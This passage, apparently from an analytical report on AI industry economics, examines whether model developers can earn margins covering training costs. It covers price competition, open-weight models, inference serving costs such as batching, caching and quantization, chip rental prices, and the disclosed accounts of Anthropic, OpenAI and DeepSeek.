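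Azhar's figure does not measure how quickly an old model would lose customers if its developer had nothing newer to offer. Many customers presumably switch to the latest Claude model because it is better, and some would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. Patel is more pessimistic, and suggested to Amodei that a developer that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margin because it would no longer have the best model.

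Amodei accepts that a developer has to keep training or fall behind. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", meaning building AI that improves AI.

This makes it hard to treat all training as optional investment in growth. In the 2024 row of Amodei's first example, revenue is $200 million. The margin is 50% after subtracting the $100 million it cost to train the model on sale, but minus 400% after subtracting the $1 billion spent on training that year. The two methods give the same margin only when each model costs the same to train as the last.

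Until then, some of the $1 billion helps keep existing customers and the rest is a bet on a much larger business. Company accounts do not separate the two. Leaving training out of gross margin makes sense if we want to know whether another request covers its own cost. But a developer that wants to stop relying on investors must also earn enough to replace its models, so it needs a gross margin well above zero.

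### What happens if a rival accepts a lower margin

MBI Deep Dives objects that Amodei assumes the 67% margin that pays for the next model. A richer competitor could push it down to, say, 30%. If prices fell enough to do that and usage did not change, the $50 billion of serving capacity in his example would support about $71 billion of revenue instead of $150 billion. Gross profit would be $21 billion, less than half of the training bill. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has profits from its other businesses, and its costs are lower because it makes more of its own technology. It can also raise the amount that smaller rivals must spend on training to keep up.

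Amodei thinks the small number of competitors will prevent this. Building a leading model takes enormous capital and rare skills, so he expects three or perhaps four companies to remain, as in cloud computing. He cites Cournot competition, an economic model in which a few companies each decide how much to sell and the price settles above cost. He adds that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. But he describes cloud margins as neither astronomical nor zero, and the company in his own example needs a margin of at least 50% to break even.

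Open-weight models could shorten the time a developer has to earn a margin on a model. Dubach points out that a $10 billion model may never earn twice its cost if a free alternative performs as well six months later.

Altman relies more on volume than on high margins. In a July 2026 interview, the host asked how OpenAI would keep recovering its training costs if competitors used its models' outputs to train cheaper ones. Altman replied that this was not among his ten biggest worries, since a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training (reported by 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, "Altman looks back on OpenAI's hardest year"). A 10% profit before training costs on $1 trillion of revenue would be $100 billion, more than OpenAI plans to spend on training in 2027. But in October 2026 its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, one-twentieth of $1 trillion.

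Sevilla and colleagues are also fairly optimistic, despite their result for GPT-5. A model that loses money can still attract customers and investors, and the research behind it helps with the next model. They expect contracts with businesses to last longer than consumer subscriptions, and think some models will stay competitive for longer than GPT-5 did.

Amodei argues that training costs will eventually level off because training cannot outgrow the economy forever. He said computing was growing about threefold a year, and he thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10% or 20%. He also said in February that Anthropic could make a profit in 2026, before training costs level off, if revenue grew fast enough. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss in the third. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, but that measure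 leaves out some of the costs behind the loss.

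## The case that competition keeps margins thin

A seller gains from falling costs only if competition does not force it to cut prices just as fast, and sceptics expect that competition will. Some argue that open-weight models limit what any developer can charge, and others argue that the big cloud companies will accept low margins on models because they earn money elsewhere. The technology writer Ed Zitron goes further, arguing that serving models itself loses money.

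### Price competition between similar models

Suppose two companies sell models that do a task equally well. Serving the task costs the first company $1.00 and the second $1.20. If both charge $2.00, either can take most of the other's customers by charging $1.95, so the other has to cut its price too. The cuts stop near $1.20, below which the second company would lose money on every task. At that price, the first company keeps about $0.20 per task, a gross margin of 17%, and the second keeps nothing.

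Neither company is sure to recover its training costs. The first would have to sell five billion tasks to pay for a $1 billion model before a better model came out. The second cannot recover any of its training costs. These costs don't keep prices up, because the companies have already spent the money and any sale above serving cost is better than no sale.

If better chips halve both companies' costs, to $0.50 and $0.60, the price falls to about $0.60 and customers get the whole saving. The first company's margin is still 17%, but it earns only $0.10 per task and must sell twice as many to make the same gross profit. If only the first company's cost halved, the price would stay near $1.20 and that company's margin would rise to 58%.

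In *Inference Is Unlikely to Ever Be a Low Marginal Cost Operational Node*, the economist Brad DeLong expects costs to fall "for everyone". He thinks developers will end up with a utility's thin margins, while the owners of chip factories, data centres and power plants earn the high profits.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo reach a similar conclusion in *Three theses on AI value capture*. Customers can switch between AI developers by editing a configuration setting, while the developers depend on a few powerful suppliers. AI chips used 9% of TSMC's N3 manufacturing output in 2025 and are forecast to use 90% in 2027.

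### Open-weight models as a price ceiling

Competition among hosts should keep the price of an open-weight model close to its serving cost. A customer satisfied with that model has little reason to pay much more for a closed one. According to the analyst Nick Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, open-weight models therefore "don't need to win market share to set the price".

Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, compares this to a contestable market, where the threat of losing customers to a new entrant holds prices down. He admits the comparison is imperfect. The theory assumes entrants can recover almost all their costs, whereas training a leading model is very expensive. He also accepts that some buyers will pay much more for better models and for contractual guarantees of service and confidentiality.

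Garicano and Saa-Requejo illustrate the ceiling with MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, which cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. But such a wide gap also counts against their argument, because Anthropic could hardly have charged nearly 22 times as much if customers had considered the two models close substitutes.

The ceiling may be lower for newer models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on a capability index and cost 60% as much. Speakers at a conference held by The Information said that open models and cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic were helping businesses control their spending (*Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*).

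However, prices per token can exaggerate the difference. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* compares Kimi K3, at $15 per million output tokens, with the closed model Sol, at $30. Kimi reportedly uses significantly more tokens per answer. If it uses twice as many, the output costs the customer the same with either model.

### Rivals that earn money elsewhere

A company with higher serving costs can still win a price war if its model helps it sell something else. Suppose one company spends $1.00 to serve a task and a second spends $1.20, but each task also brings the second company $0.40 of profit from advertising or cloud storage. The second company can charge $0.80 per task and still break even. The first must match that price, at a gross margin of minus 25%, or lose the customer.

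Several large technology companies are in a position to do this. In October 2026 Meta released a closed model and, three days later, the weights of an 816-billion-parameter one. According to Patience, Meta makes no money directly from either. Google's new Gemini agent chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job based on quality and cost. Automatic selection makes price cuts more effective because customers benefit from the cheaper model without doing anything.

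In *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, DeLong thinks Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft are burning cash to ensure that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI survives as a rival. He was once equally pessimistic about Google and Facebook, and says he was very wrong.

OpenAI told investors that its margin would rise to between 52% and 67% over five years. The pressure that MBI Deep Dives expects from richer rivals would also make that forecast harder to meet.

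The cloud companies also have reasons not to start a price war. They supply computing to the developers they compete with. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. They also sell Anthropic's models through their own marketplaces, so a lower price for Claude could reduce what they earn. It is hard to judge how much this matters to them because, as Strauss and O'Reilly point out, Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each of them.

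### When each task uses more tokens

Cheaper tokens may also not make tasks cheaper. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year. But many customers want the newest model and give it longer tasks, and reasoning models produce many intermediate tokens before they answer. Zitron, in *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*, argued in autumn 2025 that these extra tokens were raising the cost of inference and that there was no way to get better results without them.

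The cost of serving a task is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the cost per token. If the cost per token falls by 60%, the task still costs more to serve if it uses more than 2.5 times as many tokens as before. The task in the following example uses four times as many.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Serving cost per million tokens | $4.00 | $1.60 |
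| Serving cost per task | $0.40 | $0.64 |
| Usage-based price per task, at twice the serving cost | $0.80 | $1.28 |
| Gross margin with usage-based pricing | 50% | 50% |
| Gross margin on a $20 monthly plan, with 25 tasks a month | 50% | 20% |

The customer pays for the extra tokens under usage-based pricing, and the seller's gross profit per task rises from $0.40 to $0.64, but under a flat-rate plan the seller pays for them. Microsoft had this problem with its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. Copilot's weekly running cost had nearly doubled since January, according to leaked documents quoted in DSHR's Blog's *AI's Affordability Crisis* (2026), and Microsoft planned to start billing by the token.

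Zitron does not think usage-based pricing solves the problem, because useful coding work takes more computing than customers will pay for. If he is right, sellers will lose sales even though their margin on each remaining sale is healthy.

### Zitron's claims and the later accounts

Zitron argues more broadly that no realistic price both covers the cost of serving and keeps enough customers, which would be a problem even for a monopolist. Perplexity, an AI search company, spent 164% of its 2024 revenue on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor was reportedly passing all of its revenue to Anthropic. Zitron believed that the model developers were also selling below cost, which would mean these companies were losing money even at subsidised prices.

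*This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, a report from October 2025, put Anthropic's spending on Amazon's cloud at well over 100% of its revenue. But a cloud bill can include training costs, so this doesn't prove that serving its models was unprofitable.

Later accounts and estimates support two of Zitron's claims:

- He expected OpenAI to spend at least $15 billion on computing in 2025, and the estimates by Sevilla and colleagues add up to about $17 billion.
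- He doubted that Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 would last, and the company made an operating loss in the third.

They contradict three others:

- He wrote that providing inference was not profitable, but Anthropic's cost of revenue was only $4.8 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nicolas.
- He wrote that Anthropic's costs rise in line with its revenue, but figures quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, imply that its operating costs fell from about $2.75 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to $1.04 a year later.
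- He called language models "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" without the financial excess, in an interview quoted by Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, but Anthropic alone took in more than that in nine months.

In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, Zitron attributed Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million to a temporary discount. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, with a reduced fee in May and June. The full fee for those two months would have been $2.5 billion, so a 39% discount would account for the entire profit. It would not account for the gross margin, which would still be about 70% if the full $2.5 billion were added to Anthropic's cost of revenue for the first half of 2026.

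After Anthropic filed to go public, Zitron predicted in *Exit Liquidity* (2026) that the company would never look this good again, because its obligations were about to make it a very different business. His forecasts have often been wrong. Luu notes in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue then grew by 22% in 2025. Zitron's reporting has been more reliable, and the Financial Times verified the OpenAI accounts he published.

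### Scarce capacity

AI developers often can't serve every customer who wants to switch to them, unlike the cheaper company in the two-company example. Anthropic had five major outages in March 2026, and some users of its coding tool exhausted a five-hour allowance in less than 90 minutes, according to UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*.

Suppose customers would buy 100 tasks at $1.20 each, but the two companies together can serve only 80. They can raise the price until customers want only 80. If that price is $2.00, their gross margins are 50% and 40%, even though their models are identical.

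Margins can also be high when there is enough capacity to meet demand. Stratechery gives an example with three suppliers that can each produce ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. Customers want 25 units at $20, so they need all three suppliers, and the price has to cover the highest cost. The lowest-cost supplier earns a margin of 50%. The highest-cost supplier earns nothing and may go bankrupt if it has debts or research to pay for.

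Stratechery argues that Anthropic and OpenAI charge far more than they would if they had enough computing capacity, and that this makes Chinese models look cheap. It also argues that the two companies have some of the lowest costs for a given quality of answer, which would protect their margins when the shortage ends. Rivals with spare chips have found it worthwhile to rent them to Anthropic.

But the end of the shortage could bring a harsher price war than the first example suggests. If long contracts already commit the first company to $0.90 of its $1.00 serving cost, it loses less by selling a task for $0.50 than by leaving the chips idle, even though its gross margin is minus 100%. Zitron puts Anthropic's non-cancellable obligations at more than $430 billion, so a fall in demand would leave it with a lot of capacity to fill.

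### Better models and staying ahead

A developer can charge more for a better model even when capacity is plentiful. If a rival charges $1.20 and the better model saves the customer an extra $2.00 of work, its developer can charge up to $3.20. If serving the model costs $1.00, the gross margin could be as high as 69%. An open-weight model still limits the price, but the limit rises with the value of the extra quality.

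Coding agents are the first large market where customers keep paying a substantial premium for a better model, according to the newsletter Interconnects. The newsletter also predicts that developers will delay offering their best models to other companies' software, partly to stop competitors from training on the models' outputs. A developer's own products could then go longer without an equally good rival.

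Nicolas argues that a developer does not need a permanent advantage as long as it stays ahead. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, but OpenAI and Anthropic release new models about every eight weeks. By the time an open-weight model matches one of theirs, customers can already buy a better one.

Nicolas supports this with prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many models.

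| Average price per million tokens | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Open models | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Closed price as a multiple of open price | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Difference in dollars | $0.93 | $0.44 |

Open models had 70% of paid tokens in October, but closed models received 72% of the spending. The premium for closed models fell by more than half in dollars, although it grew from 4.3 to 6.2 times the open price, which is the change Nicolas emphasises. The dollar premium matters because developers pay for training in dollars. In October they had to sell slightly more than twice as many closed-model tokens to bring in the same total premium. These averages depend on which models customers chose, so they don't show how the price of any one model changed.

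OpenRouter's users may also care more about price than large companies do. Nicolas reports that OpenAI and Anthropic receive 86% of corporate spending on AI, up from 67% a year earlier. That supports the view that businesses pay for the best models, but the two companies could still enter a price war, since each can offer a leading model.

Staying ahead also costs money. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. They compare developers to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI put all its revenue from the scanner into keeping its lead, and by 1980 it needed a rescue.

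SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Anthropic, which it expects to use its high margins to fund new models that extend its lead. Stratechery expects the inference market to grow much faster than training costs, which would make such investment easier to afford. Developers could then cut their prices and still have more money for training.

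## What it costs to serve a token

How far a seller can cut its price before it loses money depends on what its tokens cost to produce. We can calculate that cost from the hardware:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine ÷ (millions of tokens it can produce in an hour × utilisation)

Suppose a server costs $24 an hour and can produce 8,000 tokens a second, or 28.8 million an hour. The seller charges $2.50 per million tokens and has no other cost of revenue.

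| Utilisation | Cost per million tokens | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.83 | 67% |
| 40% | $2.08 | 17% |
| 25% | $3.33 | −33% |

The seller breaks even when it fills a third of the server's capacity. It can improve its margin by paying less for the server, keeping it busier or getting more tokens out of it each second.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill it reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. During decode it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For each decode step, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it calculates much faster than it fetches, so most of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

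Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, built a mathematical model of these limits. One of the main examples is Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, running on Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour each. If the arithmetic units never had to wait, a million tokens would cost $0.11. Erdil calculates that they achieve only about 17% of that rate during decode and expects 50% or more during prefill, so a prompt token should cost about a third as much as an answer token. (A server can be full of paying work, with a utilisation of 100%, and still leave most of its arithmetic capacity idle.)

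Because the two phases strain different parts of a chip, large sellers often run them on separate groups of chips. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a set of hardware tests by SemiAnalysis, found that separating the phases raised output per chip at almost every speed on Nvidia's hardware.

### Serving many users at once

A chip can fetch the parameters once and use them to write the next token for many users. Engineers call this batching. In the simplest case, Erdil's formula for the cost is:

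chip time per token = the larger of
- model size ÷ (memory bandwidth × number of users)
- arithmetic per token ÷ arithmetic speed

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads its memory. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Erdil assumes that an H100 reads about 2.5 terabytes a second in practice, so reading the model takes 57 milliseconds of chip time. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.2 milliseconds.

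| Users served at once | Chip time per token | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 ms | $31 |
| 10 | 5.7 ms | $3.10 |
| 100 | 0.57 ms | $0.31 |
| About 280 or more | 0.2 ms | $0.11 |

Beyond about 280 users, arithmetic becomes the limit. A larger batch then makes everyone wait longer and saves nothing.

Real servers don't do this well. A large model has to run across several chips, which spend time exchanging results. Erdil's fuller model includes that time and gives a cost of about $0.52 per million tokens for Llama 3 70B, with 127 users sharing eight chips. Measured savings are also smaller than the simple formula suggests. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test by Zhuang and colleagues in which the cost fell by a factor of 2.6, rather than the formula's six, as simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48.

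Even so, a seller with few customers pays much more per token than a busy one with the same chips and model. This gives established companies an advantage that was missing from the price-war examples in the previous section. A new host of an open-weight model needs a lot of traffic before its cost per token approaches its rivals'.

### Long conversations and cached input

As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the text again. The chip has to read a user's whole cache each time it writes a token for that user. Since every user has a different cache, batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache the chip has to read per token.

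Erdil works out the effect for Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model that stores about 360 kilobytes per token of context. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chip reads 36 gigabytes of cache to write one token. At $2 an hour for the chip, that reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which cuts the cost of reading to about a sixth but requires more arithmetic.

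Coding agents work with very long contexts. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes AgentX, a test that imitates the traffic of 393 recorded sessions with Anthropic's coding tool. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Most of the input is earlier conversation, which the server doesn't have to process again if it has kept the cache.

Caching makes a large difference to the bill. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens, $10 for output and $0.20 for cached input, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). At those prices, a request with the median input and output lengths costs about 29 cents if none of the input is cached, and less than 5 cents if 95% of it is.

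To reuse the cache, the seller needs somewhere to store it. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on two Nvidia chips, the B200 and the B300, which has 50% more memory. A B300 server handling 384 agents had 91% of its input cached in the chips' own memory. A B200 server handling 196 agents had only 73% cached there and fetched nearly 20% from the server's slower main memory. Fetching from main memory is still much better than processing the text again, and in one test it raised output by 82%.

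### Doing less work per token

Many new models activate only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, or 3%, for each one. This reduces the arithmetic by a factor of more than 30. But the server still has to hold the whole model in memory, because different users' tokens use different parts of it.

If each token uses one part in 32, the chips fetch about 3% of the parts for a single user, 64% for a batch of 32 and 98% for a batch of 128, according to Erdil's formula. A seller therefore needs even more simultaneous users to get the full saving. The seller may also need more hardware to start with. Quilici and colleagues note that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit on a single B200 server.

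Another saving comes from storing each parameter with fewer bits, so the chip has less to fetch. Erdil estimates the effect for Llama 3 70B:

| Bits per parameter | Cost per million tokens | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.70 | 83 |
| 8 | $0.37 | 99 |
| 4 | $0.23 | 122 |

(The 16-bit cost is higher here than the $0.52 above because Erdil assumes that customers value speed more.)

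Rounding the parameters can make answers worse. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly higher with 8 bits than with 4, but their mathematics test was easy and may not show much of the loss in quality.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model propose several tokens, which the large model checks in one step. The large model keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one it rejects, then continues from there. The method preserves the large model's output probabilities, so it doesn't reduce quality. Erdil estimates that Llama 3.1 405B can generate tokens twice as fast at the same cost per token if it accepts 80% of the proposed tokens.

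Patel and colleagues tested a related method in which the model itself predicts several tokens ahead. In one configuration, the method cut the cost of serving DeepSeek R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens. Savings tend to be smaller with large batches, because the chips have less idle arithmetic capacity to check the predicted tokens.

We can't simply multiply these savings together, because the methods compete for the same idle capacity and need software that can combine them. Patel and colleagues found that several methods worked well separately on AMD's chips but gave disappointing results together.

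### Speed for one user or output for all

Large batches make tokens cheaper to serve, but each user gets them more slowly. In one set of tests in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. If a chip costs $3 an hour, the cost rises from $0.14 to $4.17 per million tokens.

Sellers can charge for the extra speed. Anthropic offered a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that was about 2.5 times as fast and cost 6 to 12 times as much. SemiAnalysis thinks such modes could have higher gross margins than ordinary service. Whether they do depends on how fast the ordinary service already is, because each further gain in speed reduces output by more than the last.

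Sellers also choose how long users wait for an answer to begin. Quilici and colleagues describe a scheduling change that raised the output of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 141% in one test, but also increased the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. That wait would be hard to accept in a chat application but might suit an agent that works for hours. A cost per token is therefore hard to interpret unless the speed and waiting time are also given.

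### Savings from newer chips and software

SemiAnalysis tests combinations of chips, models and software in a public benchmark called InferenceX, the successor to InferenceMAX. In August 2026, Quilici and colleagues found that, when serving Qwen3.5 to agents, the B300 gave 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100, whose design is one generation older. Patel and colleagues had earlier measured gains of 9.7 to 65 times for Nvidia's newer rack systems running DeepSeek R1. The largest gain was at a speed the older chips could barely reach, and the newer systems also used fewer bits per parameter.

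Newer chips also cost more to run. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, estimate that a chip in Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, costs its owner $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for the GB200. Rubin therefore has to produce 1.9 times as many tokens an hour to match the GB200's cost per token. They find that a token costs about 1.5 times as much on the GB200 as on Rubin at speeds of up to 100 tokens a second per user, and three times as much at 200. These results rely on the cloud company CoreWeave's tests of a pre-production machine, which SemiAnalysis had not verified.

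NVIDIA's own *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* gives a far higher figure, with tokens for agent traffic costing up to 35 times less on Vera Rubin than on the GB300. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result either, and "up to" presumably refers to the speed that suits Rubin best.

Better software can cut costs on chips that a seller already has. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* reports that the cost of serving the GLM 5 models to agents on B200 chips fell by 53% in one to two months in autumn 2026. It fell by 21% on the B300 and rose by 7% on AMD's MI355X. The gains shrink as engineers run out of improvements to make. Patel and colleagues found no change in cost over four months on the H200, an older chip whose software was already close to its theoretical limit.

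The cost of serving a token depends as much on the type of traffic as on the chip. On the B200, Qwen3.5 cost $0.007 per million tokens when serving agents and $0.044 when serving separate requests of about 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, most likely because most of an agent's tokens are cached input, which costs very little to process. The average cost per token can therefore fall because customers use more agents, even if no kind of token has become cheaper to serve.

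Companies that rent chips may keep less of these savings, because the chips' owners can charge more for a better chip. Erdil compared three earlier Nvidia generations at rental prices and found that each new one made Llama 3 70B only about 25% faster for each user at the same cost per token.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

In March 2025, DeepSeek published the cost of serving its V3 and R1 models over 24 hours. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* gives the cost as $87,072, assuming each Nvidia H800 chip rented for $2 an hour. At that rate, the total would rent about 1,800 chips for the full day.

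DeepSeek then calculated what it would have earned by charging R1 prices for every token:

| Type of token | Billions of tokens | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Other input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,000 |

DeepSeek reported a "cost profit margin" (profit divided by cost) of 545%, which is equivalent to a gross margin (profit divided by revenue) of about 85%. Its average cost was $0.11 per million tokens.

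The actual margin was lower because DeepSeek charged much less for V3 than for R1, gave discounts at night, and let people use its website and app for free. The company cautioned that its real revenue was much smaller, according to The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*.

We don't know how much of the theoretical revenue DeepSeek collected. The day's costs were 15% of that revenue, so its gross margin would have been about 54% if it collected a third and minus 55% if it collected a tenth. The disclosure is therefore good evidence that a company could serve a strong model cheaply in early 2025, but weak evidence that DeepSeek was making money.

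More recent statements from developers tend to be less detailed. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it said the model "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5, and its pricing reflects that". The statement indicates that the cost of serving fell but gives no figure for the reduction.

### Falling prices and falling costs

In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, five weeks after announcing the model. If the serving cost had not changed and the new price still covered it, the gross margin at the old price was at least 80%. If the margin was lower, either the cost had fallen or OpenAI was now selling below cost.

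Luna's price fell while the model stayed the same, so it is a simple case of a price decline at fixed capability. Comparisons between models depend on which ones we consider equally good. Woolf judges that GPT-6.1 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than four weeks earlier. Sol costs one-fifth as much for input and output, and one-tenth as much for cached input. That decline is faster than the tenfold yearly fall Nicolas estimates, but one pair of models is too little evidence to project a yearly rate, especially during a price war.

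Average prices fall more slowly because customers move to better models. The average price per token fell by 57% between April and October 2026 on a service from the software company Vercel that gives developers access to many models, but total spending still rose.

An index of headline input and output prices can also miss a large price cut. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, it kept the input and output prices the same but lowered the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Woolf estimates that this made coding agents 70% to 75% cheaper to use. For a request with AgentX's median input and output lengths, the saving would be about 44% if 95% of the input came from the cache, and 60% if 99% did.

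### Rents, memory and peak demand

The hourly cost in the formula rose in 2026, at least for companies that rent the newest chips.

| Chip and type of rental | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| H100, prepaid from Amazon | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 (October 2026) |
| B200, marketplace index | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (late April 2026) |
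| Chips released since 2024, median | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) |
| Chips released in 2020–2023, median | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) |
| Older chips, median | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) |

The one-year prices come from The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, Amazon's from IntuitionLabs, and the B200 prices from Tunguz (2026). Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, calculated the medians from posted prices. The mix of chips and providers listed changes from month to month, which may explain part of the increase for the newest chips.

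Suppose a seller rents a server with eight B200 chips that can produce 8,000 tokens a second, and runs it at 40% utilisation. The cost per million tokens is $1.60 at the early March rent and $3.44 at the April rent. If the seller charges $2.50 per million tokens, its gross margin falls from 36% to minus 38% in less than two months, although its model, software and customers are the same.

A company that owns its chips doesn't pay these higher rents. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a GB200 costs its owner $1.84 an hour, less than half the April rent for a B200, a closely related chip. Higher rents therefore shift much of the profit on each token from the companies that sell AI models to the companies that own the chips.

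Chip makers also take a large share. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's gross margin at 75%, so stronger competition could make chips much cheaper even without technical progress. But rivals need to offer more than a low price. According to Quilici and colleagues, serving one GLM model at high speed would have cost more per token on a competing chip than on Nvidia's, even if the competing chip had been free. It produced so few tokens that power and hosting costs outweighed the saving.

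SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the higher rents to demand from Claude Code, open-weight models and newly funded AI companies. The same demand raised the price of memory chips. Memory prices matter more as agents spread, because their long contexts take up a lot of memory. A seller can save expensive space on the AI chips by moving cached text into the server's main memory, but it still has to buy that memory.

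Demand also varies over the day. If the busiest hour brings 2.5 times the average demand, a seller that wants to serve everyone can't average more than 40% utilisation unless it finds other work for quiet hours. Night-time discounts like DeepSeek's can attract that work, and a developer can also use spare chips for research. A seller can also rent extra chips at busy times, but that can be expensive, as Anthropic's short-term purchases in 2026 show.

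### What a list price reveals

The serving cost of an open-weight model is easier to estimate than that of a closed one, because anyone can run the model and measure the cost. Using 2024 prices, Erdil found that companies hosting these models on Nvidia hardware appeared to charge less than twice what the chips cost to rent, which implies gross margins below 50%.

Patel and colleagues made a more detailed estimate for Crusoe, a cloud company that served DeepSeek R1 for $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. They estimated from their benchmark that these tokens cost Crusoe no more than $0.226 and $2.955 per million, which gives gross margins of up to 83% on input and 45% on output. For a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the combined margin would be 71%.

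The estimate assumes that Crusoe uses efficient software and has the hardware costs of a large company that owns its chips. It also leaves out idle time. At 40% utilisation the combined margin would be 26%, and Crusoe would lose money if utilisation fell below about 29%. But the benchmark assumed no cached input, so Crusoe's real costs may have been lower.

Outsiders usually don't know how many parameters a closed model has, how many users share each chip or what the developer pays for capacity. Even for a known model, the cost can vary widely between systems. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, serving DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user costs $1.41 per million tokens on one Nvidia system and $5.92 on another.

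An outsider therefore has to assume a margin to estimate cost from price. Sevilla and colleagues did this to estimate what OpenAI spent generating videos with Sora 2. They estimated that users made 330 million videos, which would have cost about $330 million at list price if each lasted ten seconds. Assuming a 20% margin, they put OpenAI's computing cost at around $250 million. A 70% margin would give about $100 million.

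## What the accounts of AI developers show

Outsiders can now read the accounts of two leading American developers. Anthropic published its results when it filed to sell shares in October 2026, and Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, published prospectuses in December 2025 before listing in Hong Kong.

Negative gross margins are rarer in these figures than the size of the losses might suggest. Anthropic had one in 2024 and MiniMax had one in 2023. OpenAI's gross margin was positive in 2024 and 2025, even though its operating loss exceeded its revenue.

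### Anthropic's revenue and compute

Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Information put its 2024 gross margin at minus 94%, which implies that serving customers that year cost about $750 million. Revenue reached $4.6 billion in 2025, and The Information reported that Anthropic expected a gross margin of about 40% for that year.

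Anthropic's prospectus gives its total compute and infrastructure expense, which includes training and research as well as serving. The table below combines figures from Parekh, Strauss and O'Reilly and Sacra. Some quarterly amounts are calculated from growth rates and nine-month totals.

| Quarter | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
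| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.9 | $2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.4 | about $1.80 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.0 | about $1.50 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.4 | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.6 | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.9 | $0.58 |

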